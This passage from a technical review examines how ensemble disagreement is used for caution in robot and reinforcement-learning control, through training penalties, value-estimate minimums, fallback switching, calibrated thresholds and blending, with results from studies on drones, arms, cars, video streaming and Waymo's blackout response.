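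They also trained a policy for a real ANYmal D from about an hour of recorded walking, or 180,000 time steps, and a video shows it controlling the robot. They report no success rate and no comparison with an unpenalized policy on the real robot. The penalty alone was also not enough for fully stable training. The real recordings lacked the ground-contact labels needed to calculate the reward, and extra data from a physics simulator helped make up for this. The best evidence for the penalty itself therefore comes from their simulated comparisons. In walking tasks, policies trained without it collided and fell, but in a robot-arm reaching task, it mattered less when the recordings covered enough movements.

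### Cutting forecasts off

A designer can also forbid uncertain steps altogether. *MOReL* (2020) classifies each state-action pair as known or unknown. According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a pair counts as unknown if the ensemble members' predictions differ by more than a threshold. When an imagined run reaches an unknown pair, it enters a permanent state called HALT and receives a reward of −κ, a large negative number.

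Yu and colleagues see an advantage in the softer penalty because it lets a policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar conditions. Suppose a route that earns 50 points begins with three uncertain steps, each penalized by 2 points. The soft penalty subtracts only 6 points, so the policy can still take the route, while the cut-off rules it out. But the cut-off is safer if the model is wrong about the 50 points, because the soft penalty would still let the policy pursue them.

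*Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) gives evidence that a cut-off can be essential. It adds a planner to trained policies for a simulated robot arm and a one-legged hopper, to improve each action while the robot moves. To prepare for changed conditions, the planner allows for outcomes somewhat worse than the dynamics models predict, by shifting each predicted state, within a fixed radius, towards the state with the lowest estimated value. It cuts a forecast short when any two ensemble members' predictions differ by more than a threshold. On the arm, planning with the cut-off performed better than the original policy under changed conditions, but planning without it performed worse than the original policy.

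Herremans and colleagues set the threshold h by hand for each robot, lowering it when performance in normal conditions collapsed. They used 0.05 for the arm and 5.0 for the hopper, so a threshold from one robot is no guide to another. Speed is also a limit, since each decision took 0.015 seconds for the arm and 0.09 seconds for the hopper on a fast graphics processor, longer than the 0.01 seconds between a drone's updates.

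*A Control-Centric Benchmark for Video Prediction* (Tian, Finn and Wu, 2023) found much less benefit from a soft penalty in planning. Its planner controls a simulated robot arm by predicting the next ten camera images for each candidate action sequence and comparing them with an image of the goal. The researchers trained four prediction models and subtracted a penalty based on the largest deviation of any model from the average prediction. Compared with a single model, this did slightly better at pushing a block off a table, about equally well at pressing a button and slightly worse at opening a sliding door. With only two test runs per method, these differences could be due to chance. The penalty may have helped so little because it measured disagreement between whole images, so harmless disagreement about the shading of a table could count as much as disagreement about the position of the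 door.

### Taking the lowest of several value estimates

Value functions can also build in caution. SAC-N trains N value functions, or critics, and relies on the lowest of their estimates. Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give its training target as

y = r + γ [minᵢ Qᵢ(s′, a′) − α log π(a′ | s′)]

where a′ is the action that the policy chooses in the next state s′. The term with α rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied.

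Suppose five critics estimate the value of a familiar action at 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2, and that of an untried action at 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18. Ranking the actions by their average estimate favors the untried one, 12 to 10, but ranking them by their lowest estimate favors the familiar one, 9.8 to 6.

The number of critics controls the size of the penalty. Upadhyay (2026) explains in *UNIQ* that if the estimates follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the lowest of N estimates is on average μ − c(N)σ. The factor c(N) is 1.54 for 10 critics, 2.51 for 100 and 3.04 for 500, so doubling the penalty from 10 critics takes more than 500 critics. This helps explain why SAC-N needed 200 to 500 critics on the hopping robot in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (2021).

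The same paper introduces EDAC, which needed fewer than 50 there. EDAC adds a training term that discourages the critics' estimates from rising or falling together as the action changes. Suppose recorded flights stop at 60% thrust, where all critics estimate 10. If their estimates rise by between 1 and 3 points for each further 10% of thrust, the lowest estimate at full thrust is 14, so choosing by the lowest estimate still favors full thrust. If the changes range from −2 to 2 instead, the lowest estimate at full thrust is 2, well below the 10 at 60% thrust.

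Upadhyay compiled published scores for nine standard tasks with simulated robots, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert level. EDAC and SAC-N, which use large ensembles, averaged 92.9 and 83.5. ReBRAC, which uses only two carefully tuned critics, averaged 89.7, and IQL, which avoids evaluating untried actions during training, averaged 81.6. Large ensembles can therefore produce the best policies, but much simpler methods come close.

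### Why critics need separate targets

SAC-N and EDAC train every critic towards the same target, which already contains the lowest estimate. This can make the critics less cautious than separate targets would. Suppose three critics agree that 60% thrust is worth 10 but disagree about the state that 40% thrust leads to, so their own targets for 40% thrust would be 8, 10 and 12. Each critic extends a straight line through its two values to full thrust, which no recording contains. With separate targets, they value full thrust at 14, 10 and 6, so the lowest estimate is 6. With the shared target of 8, all three value it at 14.

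| Critic | Own target at 40% thrust | Estimate at 100% thrust | Shared target at 40% thrust | Estimate at 100% thrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 14 | 8 | 14 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 14 |
| 3 | 12 | 6 | 8 | 14 |

With separate targets, the critics disagree about full thrust, and the lowest estimate is 6. With the shared target, they all estimate 14, because lowering the value of 40% thrust has made the line steeper. The disagreement that should have given a warning has disappeared. Ghasemipour and colleagues argued in 2022 that shared pessimistic targets can produce estimates that are in effect optimistic, and that each ensemble member should learn from its own target.

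Chenreddy and Delage point out a related weakness in their generalized version of SAC-N. Since all critics are trained toward the same target, the training loss can be lowest when they agree completely. Something other than the loss, such as stopping the training early, has to keep their estimates different.

### When caution costs too much

SAC-N takes the lowest of its critics' estimates for each action separately. Suppose one critic estimates the value of going left at 10 and going right at 2, and another estimates the reverse. A policy that chooses each side half the time has a value of 6 under either critic, but SAC-N assigns it a value of 2.

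Chenreddy and Delage replace the separate minimums with an ellipsoid, a region fitted around the critics' joint estimates for all actions, and use the worst point inside it. Their preferred version covers 90% of the critics, leaving out the most extreme. They tested it on a simulated lunar lander with recordings from three controllers that differed in risk tolerance. A score of 100 matches the risk-neutral controller, and the three controllers averaged 89.

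| Recorded steps | SAC-N | Ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 69 | 97 |
| 10,000 | 93 | 101 |
| 100,000 | 98 | 104 |

With 1,000 steps, SAC-N performed worse than the controllers that supplied its data. A version that judged the actions jointly but kept every critic scored only 74, which suggests that leaving out extreme critics accounted for much of the gain. A single network that imitates an ensemble also reached 97. The advantage was smaller in a pole-balancing task, where SAC-N scored 76 and the ellipsoid 79 with 1,000 steps, both below the recorded controllers' average of 90.

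Upadhyay's results show how much a badly chosen penalty can hurt performance. UNIQ subtracts κσ from the average of three value networks' estimates, where σ is the standard deviation of those estimates. The table gives scores for four tasks with different values of κ. "Mixed data" means recordings from many stages of another policy's training.

| κ | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Hopper, mixed data | Walker2d | Average |
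|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.7 | 45.4 | 58.1 | 82.5 | 57.7 |
| 0.5 | 45.4 | 47.7 | 47.5 | 77.4 | 54.5 |
| 1 | 45.8 | 54.9 | 13.7 | 77.4 | 48.0 |
| 2 | 44.5 | 50.1 | 16.7 | 69.8 | 45.3 |

Each score comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little. But setting κ to 1 cut the score by three quarters on the hopper with mixed data, and gave the best result on the other hopper dataset. On average, using no penalty worked best. A single value network, which produces no disagreement to penalize, averaged 59.1, almost the same as the 59.4 of the full method with κ chosen for each task.

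UNIQ also calibrates its disagreement by dividing it by a typical error on held-out recordings. With κ = 1, the score on the hopper with mixed data was still low, at 13.7 with calibration and 16.1 without. This is because, in the method's formulas, κ multiplies the uncalibrated σ, while the calibrated figure controls how optimistic a main value network is. In a larger test with three runs per task, UNIQ averaged 85.2 on the nine standard tasks, above IQL's 81.6. Its score of 101.6 on the hopper with mixed data, which Upadhyay singles out as a strength, came with κ set to zero.

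### Conditions the controller did not choose

A penalty on disagreement works by changing which option the controller chooses. If a drone can fly either through a gorge with unknown winds or over a familiar field, the penalty favours the field. But if a storm reaches the drone over the field, there may be no familiar option left for the penalty to favour.

Suppose the drone's planner predicts rewards of 5 for holding position, 4 for descending and 3 for flying home. If the storm makes u equal to 8 for all three, the penalty lowers each score by the same amount and the drone holds position, as it would without an ensemble. With a cut-off, all three forecasts may end immediately in HALT with the same reward of −κ, leaving the planner no basis for choosing. The penalty helps only if some action is less uncertain than the others. If descending had a u of 3, the planner would choose it at λ =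 1. That action would have the best trade-off between predicted reward and disagreement among the models, but it might not be the safest.

MOPO, MOReL and SAC-N use the ensemble only to train the policy. The finished policy chooses its actions without computing any disagreement, so it can be as overconfident as any other policy in conditions far outside its training, such as a storm.

Training that avoids unfamiliar states may leave a policy unprepared for them. The real recordings that Li and colleagues used contain no falls or collisions, and the penalty discourages the policy from entering states outside those recordings. This is sensible while the robot can stay upright, but if someone knocks it over, neither the dynamics model nor the policy has learned how to get it up.

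Most of these studies tested policies under the same physics that produced the recordings, so they provide little evidence about how policies handle changed physics. Herremans and colleagues, an exception, changed the hopper's mass and friction and the arm's damping and gear ratio. Their full planner lost less performance than the original policy in every case. When they kept the planner's disagreement cut-off but removed its assumption that outcomes would be worse than predicted, it still helped considerably on the arm but brought no gain in many of the other tests. The cut-off protected the planner from errors in its own models, while much of the resilience to changed physics came from the pessimistic assumption.

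*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (Danesh, Wabartha et al., 2025) uses disagreement between critics to decide when a policy needs more training. The method starts with a small set of recordings from the place where the robot will work. If the critics disagree too much about those recordings, it widens the range of conditions in the simulator, such as the robot's mass, and trains the policy further, repeating this until the disagreement falls below a threshold. Each critic learns from its own target, which avoids the problem with shared targets. This approach can prepare a policy for harsh conditions instead of steering it away from them, but only if someone has already recorded those conditions and the simulator can reproduce them.

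## Handing control to a fallback when members disagree

An ensemble that keeps running during flight might help a drone already in a storm, whereas a penalty on disagreement during training cannot. If the ensemble's members disagree too much, the system can hand control to a simpler or more cautious fallback controller. Experiments with such switches test the fourth premise, that acting on disagreement helps, in a running machine.

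### The switching rule

Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a rule with four parts: an uncertainty score, a threshold, a required number of consecutive alarms, and a fallback. If uₜ is the score at update t, C the threshold and l the required number of alarms, the fallback takes over as soon as

min(uₜ₋ₗ₊₁, …, uₜ) > C

Requiring several alarms in a row filters out brief spikes. If a drone computes its disagreement score 100 times a second and 5% of scores in normal flight exceed the threshold, a fallback that needs only one alarm would trigger about five times a second. If the scores were independent, three in a row would exceed the threshold about once every 80 seconds, and waiting for the third would delay a correct switch by 20 milliseconds. Real scores are not independent, because a half-second gust can raise 50 of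 them in a row. The filter therefore removes fewer false alarms than this estimate.

A low disagreement threshold often gives the fallback control when the learned controller would have done better, while a high one leaves the learned controller in control for too long. The best threshold depends on how good the fallback is. Suppose the learned controller would crash in 100 of 1,000 flights, and disagreement exceeds the threshold in 80 of those and in 90 of the other 900. If the fallback crashes in 10% of the 170 flights it takes over, there are 17 crashes in those flights and 20 in the rest, for a total of 37 instead of 100. If it crashes in half of them, the total is 105. Switching reduces crashes only if the fallback crashes in less than 47% of the flights it takes over, because the learned controller would have crashed in 80 of those 170.

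### Calibrating the threshold

Conformal calibration is a way of choosing the threshold so that false alarms have a known rate. Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager (2024), in *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles*, use it for a simulated car that has to avoid a pedestrian. The designer records N scores in normal conditions, sorts them from lowest to highest, and sets C to the score in position

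K = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

where δ is the acceptable rate of false alarms and the brackets mean rounding up. The method assumes that the recorded scores and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The next score is then equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the ranking. Contreras and colleagues used N = 100 and K = 97, so a normal score lands above the threshold in 4 of 101 places, or 4% of the time. This holds even if the ensemble's predictions are poor.

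The 4% false alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 100 scores the designer might have recorded. The rate varies from set to set, with a standard deviation of about 1.9 percentage points.

Successive scores from one recording are not exchangeable, because neighbouring moments resemble each other. Contreras and colleagues therefore took one random moment from each of 100 recorded road crossings. The guarantee applies only to a single random moment, and the chance of a false alarm is higher over a whole crossing. In a separate test on recorded city traffic, they used the spread predicted by one large model instead of an ensemble, and again calibrated for a 4% false-alarm rate per moment. The detector raised at least one false alarm in 13.9% of normal pedestrian tracks.

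Extreme conditions violate the assumption, since scores from a storm do not come from the same distribution as scores from ordinary weather. The guarantee about false alarms still holds, because an alarm in a storm is correct, but it does not cover missed alarms. If five policies all command full throttle at an extreme input, they disagree less than in normal flight, and no threshold calibrated on normal flights would trigger an alarm.

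### A planner with a cautious second mode

The car's planner uses a fallback that needs no training data. Ten small networks predict the pedestrian's next position from the previous 14, and the planner measures their disagreement as the largest variance of their predictions in any direction. If this variance is below a threshold, the planner avoids the average predicted path. If it is above the threshold, the planner ignores the predictions and avoids every place the pedestrian could reach at 4.5 m/s, roughly the speed of a short sprint.

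Contreras and colleagues tested the planner on ten recorded crossings and on altered versions in which the pedestrian turned after 1.3 seconds and ran at the car. They compared it with four alternatives, including one that adds a conformally calibrated safety margin to the predictions and one that avoids a calibrated region that the pedestrian might reach. The table omits the second of these because it was about as cautious as the planner's cautious mode on its own and also avoided every collision.

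| Planner | Got past a normal pedestrian | Avoided every collision with an attacking one |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble predictions only | 70% | No |
| Predictions with a calibrated margin | 60% | No |
| Cautious mode only | Never | Yes |
| Switch between predictions and cautious mode | 60% | Yes |

The calibrated margin failed because it was sized using errors on normal crossings, which did not predict the errors during an attack. The switch worked because it relied on calibration only to control false alarms, and on a physical limit on running speed for safety.

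The detector flagged 4.4% of normal moments and 91.3% of moments after the attack began. In every attack, the misses were the first two checks after the pedestrian turned. The planner checked about every 0.2 seconds, so it reacted after roughly half a second, in which a car at the starting speed of 10 m/s travels 5 m. The pedestrian typically started about 40 m ahead, which left room to react. None of the ten attacks ended in a collision, but that result is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 26%. The fallback also depends on an assumed top speed for the pedestrian, which someone on an electric scooter would exceed.

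### The video-streaming experiment

In the car experiment, the ensemble predicted another person's movements. Rotman and colleagues compared ensembles of policies with ensembles of value functions, on a task where a bad decision is only annoying. A video client downloads a film in pieces of about four seconds and chooses one of six picture qualities for each piece. The reward is

Σ Rₙ − μ Σ Tₙ − Σ |Rₙ₊₁ − Rₙ|

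where Rₙ is the data rate of piece n, Tₙ the time the film stalls while that piece downloads, and μ the weight on stalling. The last term penalizes changes in quality. The learned controller was Pensieve, a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The fallback was a simple rule that chooses the quality from the amount of film already downloaded.

Rotman and colleagues used six sets of network conditions: recordings from a Norwegian 3G and a Belgian 4G network, and four artificial sets. They trained Pensieve on each set and tested it on the other five, which gave 30 mismatched pairs. They tried three signals for the switch:

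- **Policy disagreement:** five policies trained from different starting weights, scored by how far their action probabilities lie from the average.
- **Value disagreement:** five value functions for a single policy, scored by the distance of their estimates from the average.
- **Novelty detection:** no ensemble, only a classifier that learns which patterns of recent network speed are normal and flags the rest.

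To make the comparison fair, they set the thresholds so that all three switches performed equally well on familiar networks. There, the switches did better than the fallback but worse than Pensieve alone, because false alarms sometimes switched control to the fallback.

For the mismatched pairs, results are given on a scale where 0 is the result of choosing qualities at random and 1 is the fallback's result. Without a switch, Pensieve usually scored below 1 and sometimes below 0. All three switches improved its mean, median and worst result. But with policy disagreement the mean was still below 0, worse than random choice. Policy disagreement also had the highest median by a small margin, so it worked in most pairs but failed very badly in some. Novelty detection had the best mean and the best worst case, while value disagreement had the best single result.

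Rotman and colleagues conjecture that the five policies had learned different but equally good ways of streaming, and so disagreed even on familiar networks. The threshold then had to be high to match the other switches' performance on those networks, and disagreement often stayed below it when there was real trouble. The value functions avoided this problem because they all estimated the value of the same policy, a quantity with one right answer. Rotman and colleagues did not test the conjecture, though it fits the example of a drone that can pass a tree on either side.

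Two details of their score may have worsened the result. First, they discarded the two members furthest from the average before computing disagreement. If three policies choose low quality and two choose high quality, the two are discarded and the remaining three agree. Second, the switch responded to the variance of the disagreement over the last five steps, not to its level. On a network that is unfamiliar from the first second, disagreement could be high but steady, so its variance would be close to zero. These details cannot fully explain the result, because value disagreement went through the same steps and did better. Still, the result is stronger evidence against this score than against policy ensembles in general.

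The switch based on the novelty detector performed best on average. Training the detector took less than eight seconds, compared with about four hours for each value function and eight hours for each policy.

### A robot in a chemistry laboratory

Policy disagreement did better in a robot study. In *SAFE-CHEM*, Jones, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) trained up to 15 policies to copy demonstrations of three laboratory tasks: lifting a container, moving it to another instrument, and inserting a vial into a rack. Each policy learned from a random quarter of 4,000 demonstrations, and a simulated arm carried out their average action 50 times a second.

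The switch monitors the variance of the members' commands for each of seven parts of the action. The strictest threshold is set so that 90% of the variances in successful runs fall below it. A part counts as uncertain if its variance reaches the threshold in at least 8 of the last 9 or 10 steps, and the fallback takes over if more than two parts are uncertain. Detecting this takes at least 0.16 seconds. The fallback is a rule-based controller that works through the task in fixed stages, more slowly than the learned policies.

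The table gives success rates from three sets of 100 attempts, with the strictest threshold.

| Members | Lifting | With switch | Moving | With switch | Insertion | With switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | – | 68% | – | 21% | – |
| 5 | 83% | 96% | 64% | 94% | 52% | 60% |
| 10 | 93% | 96% | 69% | 96% | 55% | 67% |
| 15 | 92% | 98% | 83% | 97% | 42% | 68% |

The switch raised the success rate for every task and ensemble size. Without it, adding members did not always help, and on insertion the success rate fell from 55% with ten members to 42% with 15. Jones and colleagues suggest that larger ensembles produce smaller, overcautious movements, so the robot runs out of time. Averaging conflicting actions could plausibly have this effect, but going from ten to 15 members should change the average only slightly. Some of the five added policies may have been worse at insertion. With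 the switch, the 15-member ensemble reached 68%, so the fallback made up for the decline.

These results don't show how much of the improvement came from the disagreement signal, because the comparison leaves out the rule-based controller on its own. That controller might have succeeded just as often if it had controlled the arm from the start. The tests also drew the objects' positions from the same 20 cm square as the training data, so they provide little evidence about extreme conditions. Jones and colleagues also ran the moving task on a real arm but did not report success rates.

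Some failures went undetected because the members still agreed, such as when a vial sat slightly wrong in the rack, and the fallback could not always correct the position afterwards. The fallback also sometimes tipped the container when it took over at a bad moment in the lifting task. On insertion, a single policy dropped or tipped the vial in 62% of attempts, compared with 23% for 15 members with the strictest switch. This improvement came from using an ensemble, and switching did not reduce such accidents further.

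### Alarms that come too late

A fallback has to start from the position and speed at which the learned controller hands over the machine. If a drone flies towards a wall at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², it needs 10 m to stop. A fallback can stop it if disagreement between the members triggers the handover 12 m from the wall, but no fallback can brake in time if the handover comes at 8 m.

*Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* proposes that the robot hand control to a surgeon when its policies disagree too much. Disagreement is measured by the largest entry in the covariance matrix of the policies' actions, and the robot would hand over control when this value exceeds a limit set by a statistical test. In a simulator, the robot dropped the needle at step 8, but the test did not detect this until step 30, probably because the gripper and the practice tissue mostly hid the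 needle from the camera.

The delay may be even longer in practice, because the detector used the highest score from 12 repeated runs, while a robot in an operating theatre has only the current run. The experiment displayed the alarms but let the policy continue, so it did not test whether a surgeon could take over in time or whether the handover would help.

The same system has a second safeguard that does not depend on disagreement between ensemble members. Once the needle has entered the tissue, a filter limits the robot's velocity so that the tip stays inside an ellipsoid around the wound. The filter works even if the members agree on a dangerous movement, but it relies on someone placing the ellipsoid correctly. The researchers could test it only on a recorded movement, because the simulator's control loop was too slow.

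### Fallbacks that also fail

*Improving the Resilience of Quadrotors in Underground Environments* (Ward, Paral and colleagues, 2025) measures how often the fallback itself fails. In its simulated drones, a network called a normalizing flow triggers the switch to the fallback, instead of ensemble disagreement. The network estimates how probable the drone's surroundings would be in the training environment, and a slower, more careful controller takes over when that probability is too low.

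The table gives results for 100 flights in each of two unfamiliar environments: a room full of pillars and a large cavern mapped from a real site. Ward and colleagues trained the learned controller in a room with a single block and in a set of tunnels. The conventional planner in the last row tries random commands in a physics model, without the trained network that suggests commands to the learned controller.

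| Controller | Success, pillars | Flight time | Success, cavern | Flight time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 71% | 28 s | 76% | 38 s |
| Careful | 94% | 60 s | 86% | 133 s |
| Switching | 92% | 51 s | 84% | 51 s |
| Conventional planner | 93% | 37 s | 78% | 41 s |

In the cavern, the switching system gained most of the careful controller's reliability and took well under half as long to fly. But the careful controller failed in 14% of those flights, so handing over to it would not have made the drone safe even with a perfect detector. Among the pillars, the conventional planner needed no detector, succeeded about as often as the switching system and was faster. Evaluations of a switching system should therefore compare it with a good conventional controller as well as with the learned controller it protects.

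### When many machines ask for help at once

A common fallback is to stop and ask a person. But an extreme event can affect every machine in a fleet at once, so they may all stop and ask for help at the same time. Tests of single machines cannot reveal this problem.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco, where Waymo operates driverless taxis. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes request a confirmation check. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but requests spiked and the backlog delayed responses, which added to congestion. *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. A Waymo representative told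 a state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

Waymo's account does not connect the requests with disagreement between networks, so this is not a test of ensembles. But any fallback that relies on human help can create the same queue. Suppose 20 operators each need 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 40 a minute. If a power cut causes 60 requests a minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the newest will wait 15 minutes.

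Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and it found them effective in smaller power cuts. After this larger one, it began giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This information makes power cuts less unfamiliar to the cars, but it doesn't help with kinds of events that nobody has anticipated.

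### Blending instead of switching

An abrupt switch can make a robot jerk, especially if the score hovers around the threshold. Rana, Dasagi and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Uncertainty-Aware Deployment of Simulation Trained Policies on Real-World Robots*, therefore blend two controllers. If the policy ensemble's command is a with variance A, and a conventional controller's command is b with variance B, the blended command is centred on

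(B·a + A·b) / (A + B)

A is the ensemble's total variance, not just the disagreement between its members. Suppose the policy's command is a = 0.8, the conventional controller's is b = 0.2, and B = 0.04. If A is 0.01, the result is 0.68, close to the policy's command. If A rises to 0.36, the result is 0.26, close to the conventional controller's command.

On a real wheeled robot in a cluttered office, a single learned policy collided on both test routes. The conventional controller completed them in 274 and 277 seconds, and the blend in 135 and 117 seconds. On a real arm reaching for targets, the blend and the conventional controller both succeeded 98.2% of the time, compared with 78.6% for the single policy. The blend also kept the arm in positions from which it could move more freely. Rana and colleagues did not test an ensemble without blending, so some of the advantage over the single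 policy may have come from using an ensemble.

Blending requires the size of the uncertainty estimates to be accurate, but a switch can work with estimates that only rank situations correctly, given a suitable threshold. If the ensemble's standard deviation is five times too small, A is 0.0144 instead of 0.36, and the blended command is 0.64 instead of 0.26. The robot then mostly follows the policy when it should not. Blending can also average two safe commands into an unsafe one if the policy would go left around an obstacle and the conventional controller would go right.

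### Limiting the learned part

A designer can also limit the harm the network can do without using a detector. In *Neural-ESO* (Zhang, Suganda and colleagues, 2026), a network predicts the disturbance that acts on a drone near the ground, where air from the rotors pushes back on it. A conventional observer compares the drone's measured motion with the motion expected from physics and estimates any disturbance the network missed. The controller counteracts the sum of the two estimates at every update, so a wrong prediction from the network leaves more for the observer to estimate.

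The network also has a limited slope, meaning that its output can change by at most L times as much as its input. Zhang and colleagues use this limit to prove that the drone's errors stay bounded if the true disturbance and the commands change at limited rates and the controller's gains satisfy certain conditions. The bound may be large, however, and the network's output can still grow as the input moves further from the training data.

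The test used a real drone whose network had learned only from landings on flat ground. The table gives average height errors in centimetres for normal landings, landings beside a slope, and fast flight close to the ground. The error in fast flight is a root-mean-square over the flight, so it cannot be compared directly with the landing errors.

| Controller | Normal landing | Beside a slope | Fast flight |
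|---|---|---|---|
| Basic controller with network | 2.49 | 3.74 | 5.47 |
| Basic controller with observer | 1.84 | 0.66 | 1.91 |
| Basic controller with both | 0.37 | 1.53 | 4.09 |

The combination was best in familiar conditions. In both unfamiliar tests, it did better than the network alone but worse than the observer alone, so the observer reduced the error from bad predictions but didn't eliminate it. In fast flight, a detector that switched the network off immediately would have cut the error from 4.09 cm to about 1.91 cm, so a good warning signal could still help a design like this.

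A lower slope limit reduces the network's influence. Lowering the limit L from 1 to 0.5 reduced the error beside the slope from 1.53 cm to 0.63 cm, but raised it in normal landings from 0.37 cm to 0.71 cm. A switching threshold involves the same trade-off, but the slope limit applies all the time and does not depend on recognizing unfamiliar conditions.

The observer kept the drone flying in the fast test, so Zhang and colleagues could safely record data from it. After they retrained the network on 30 seconds of this data, the combined controller's error fell to 0.89 cm, less than half that of the observer alone.
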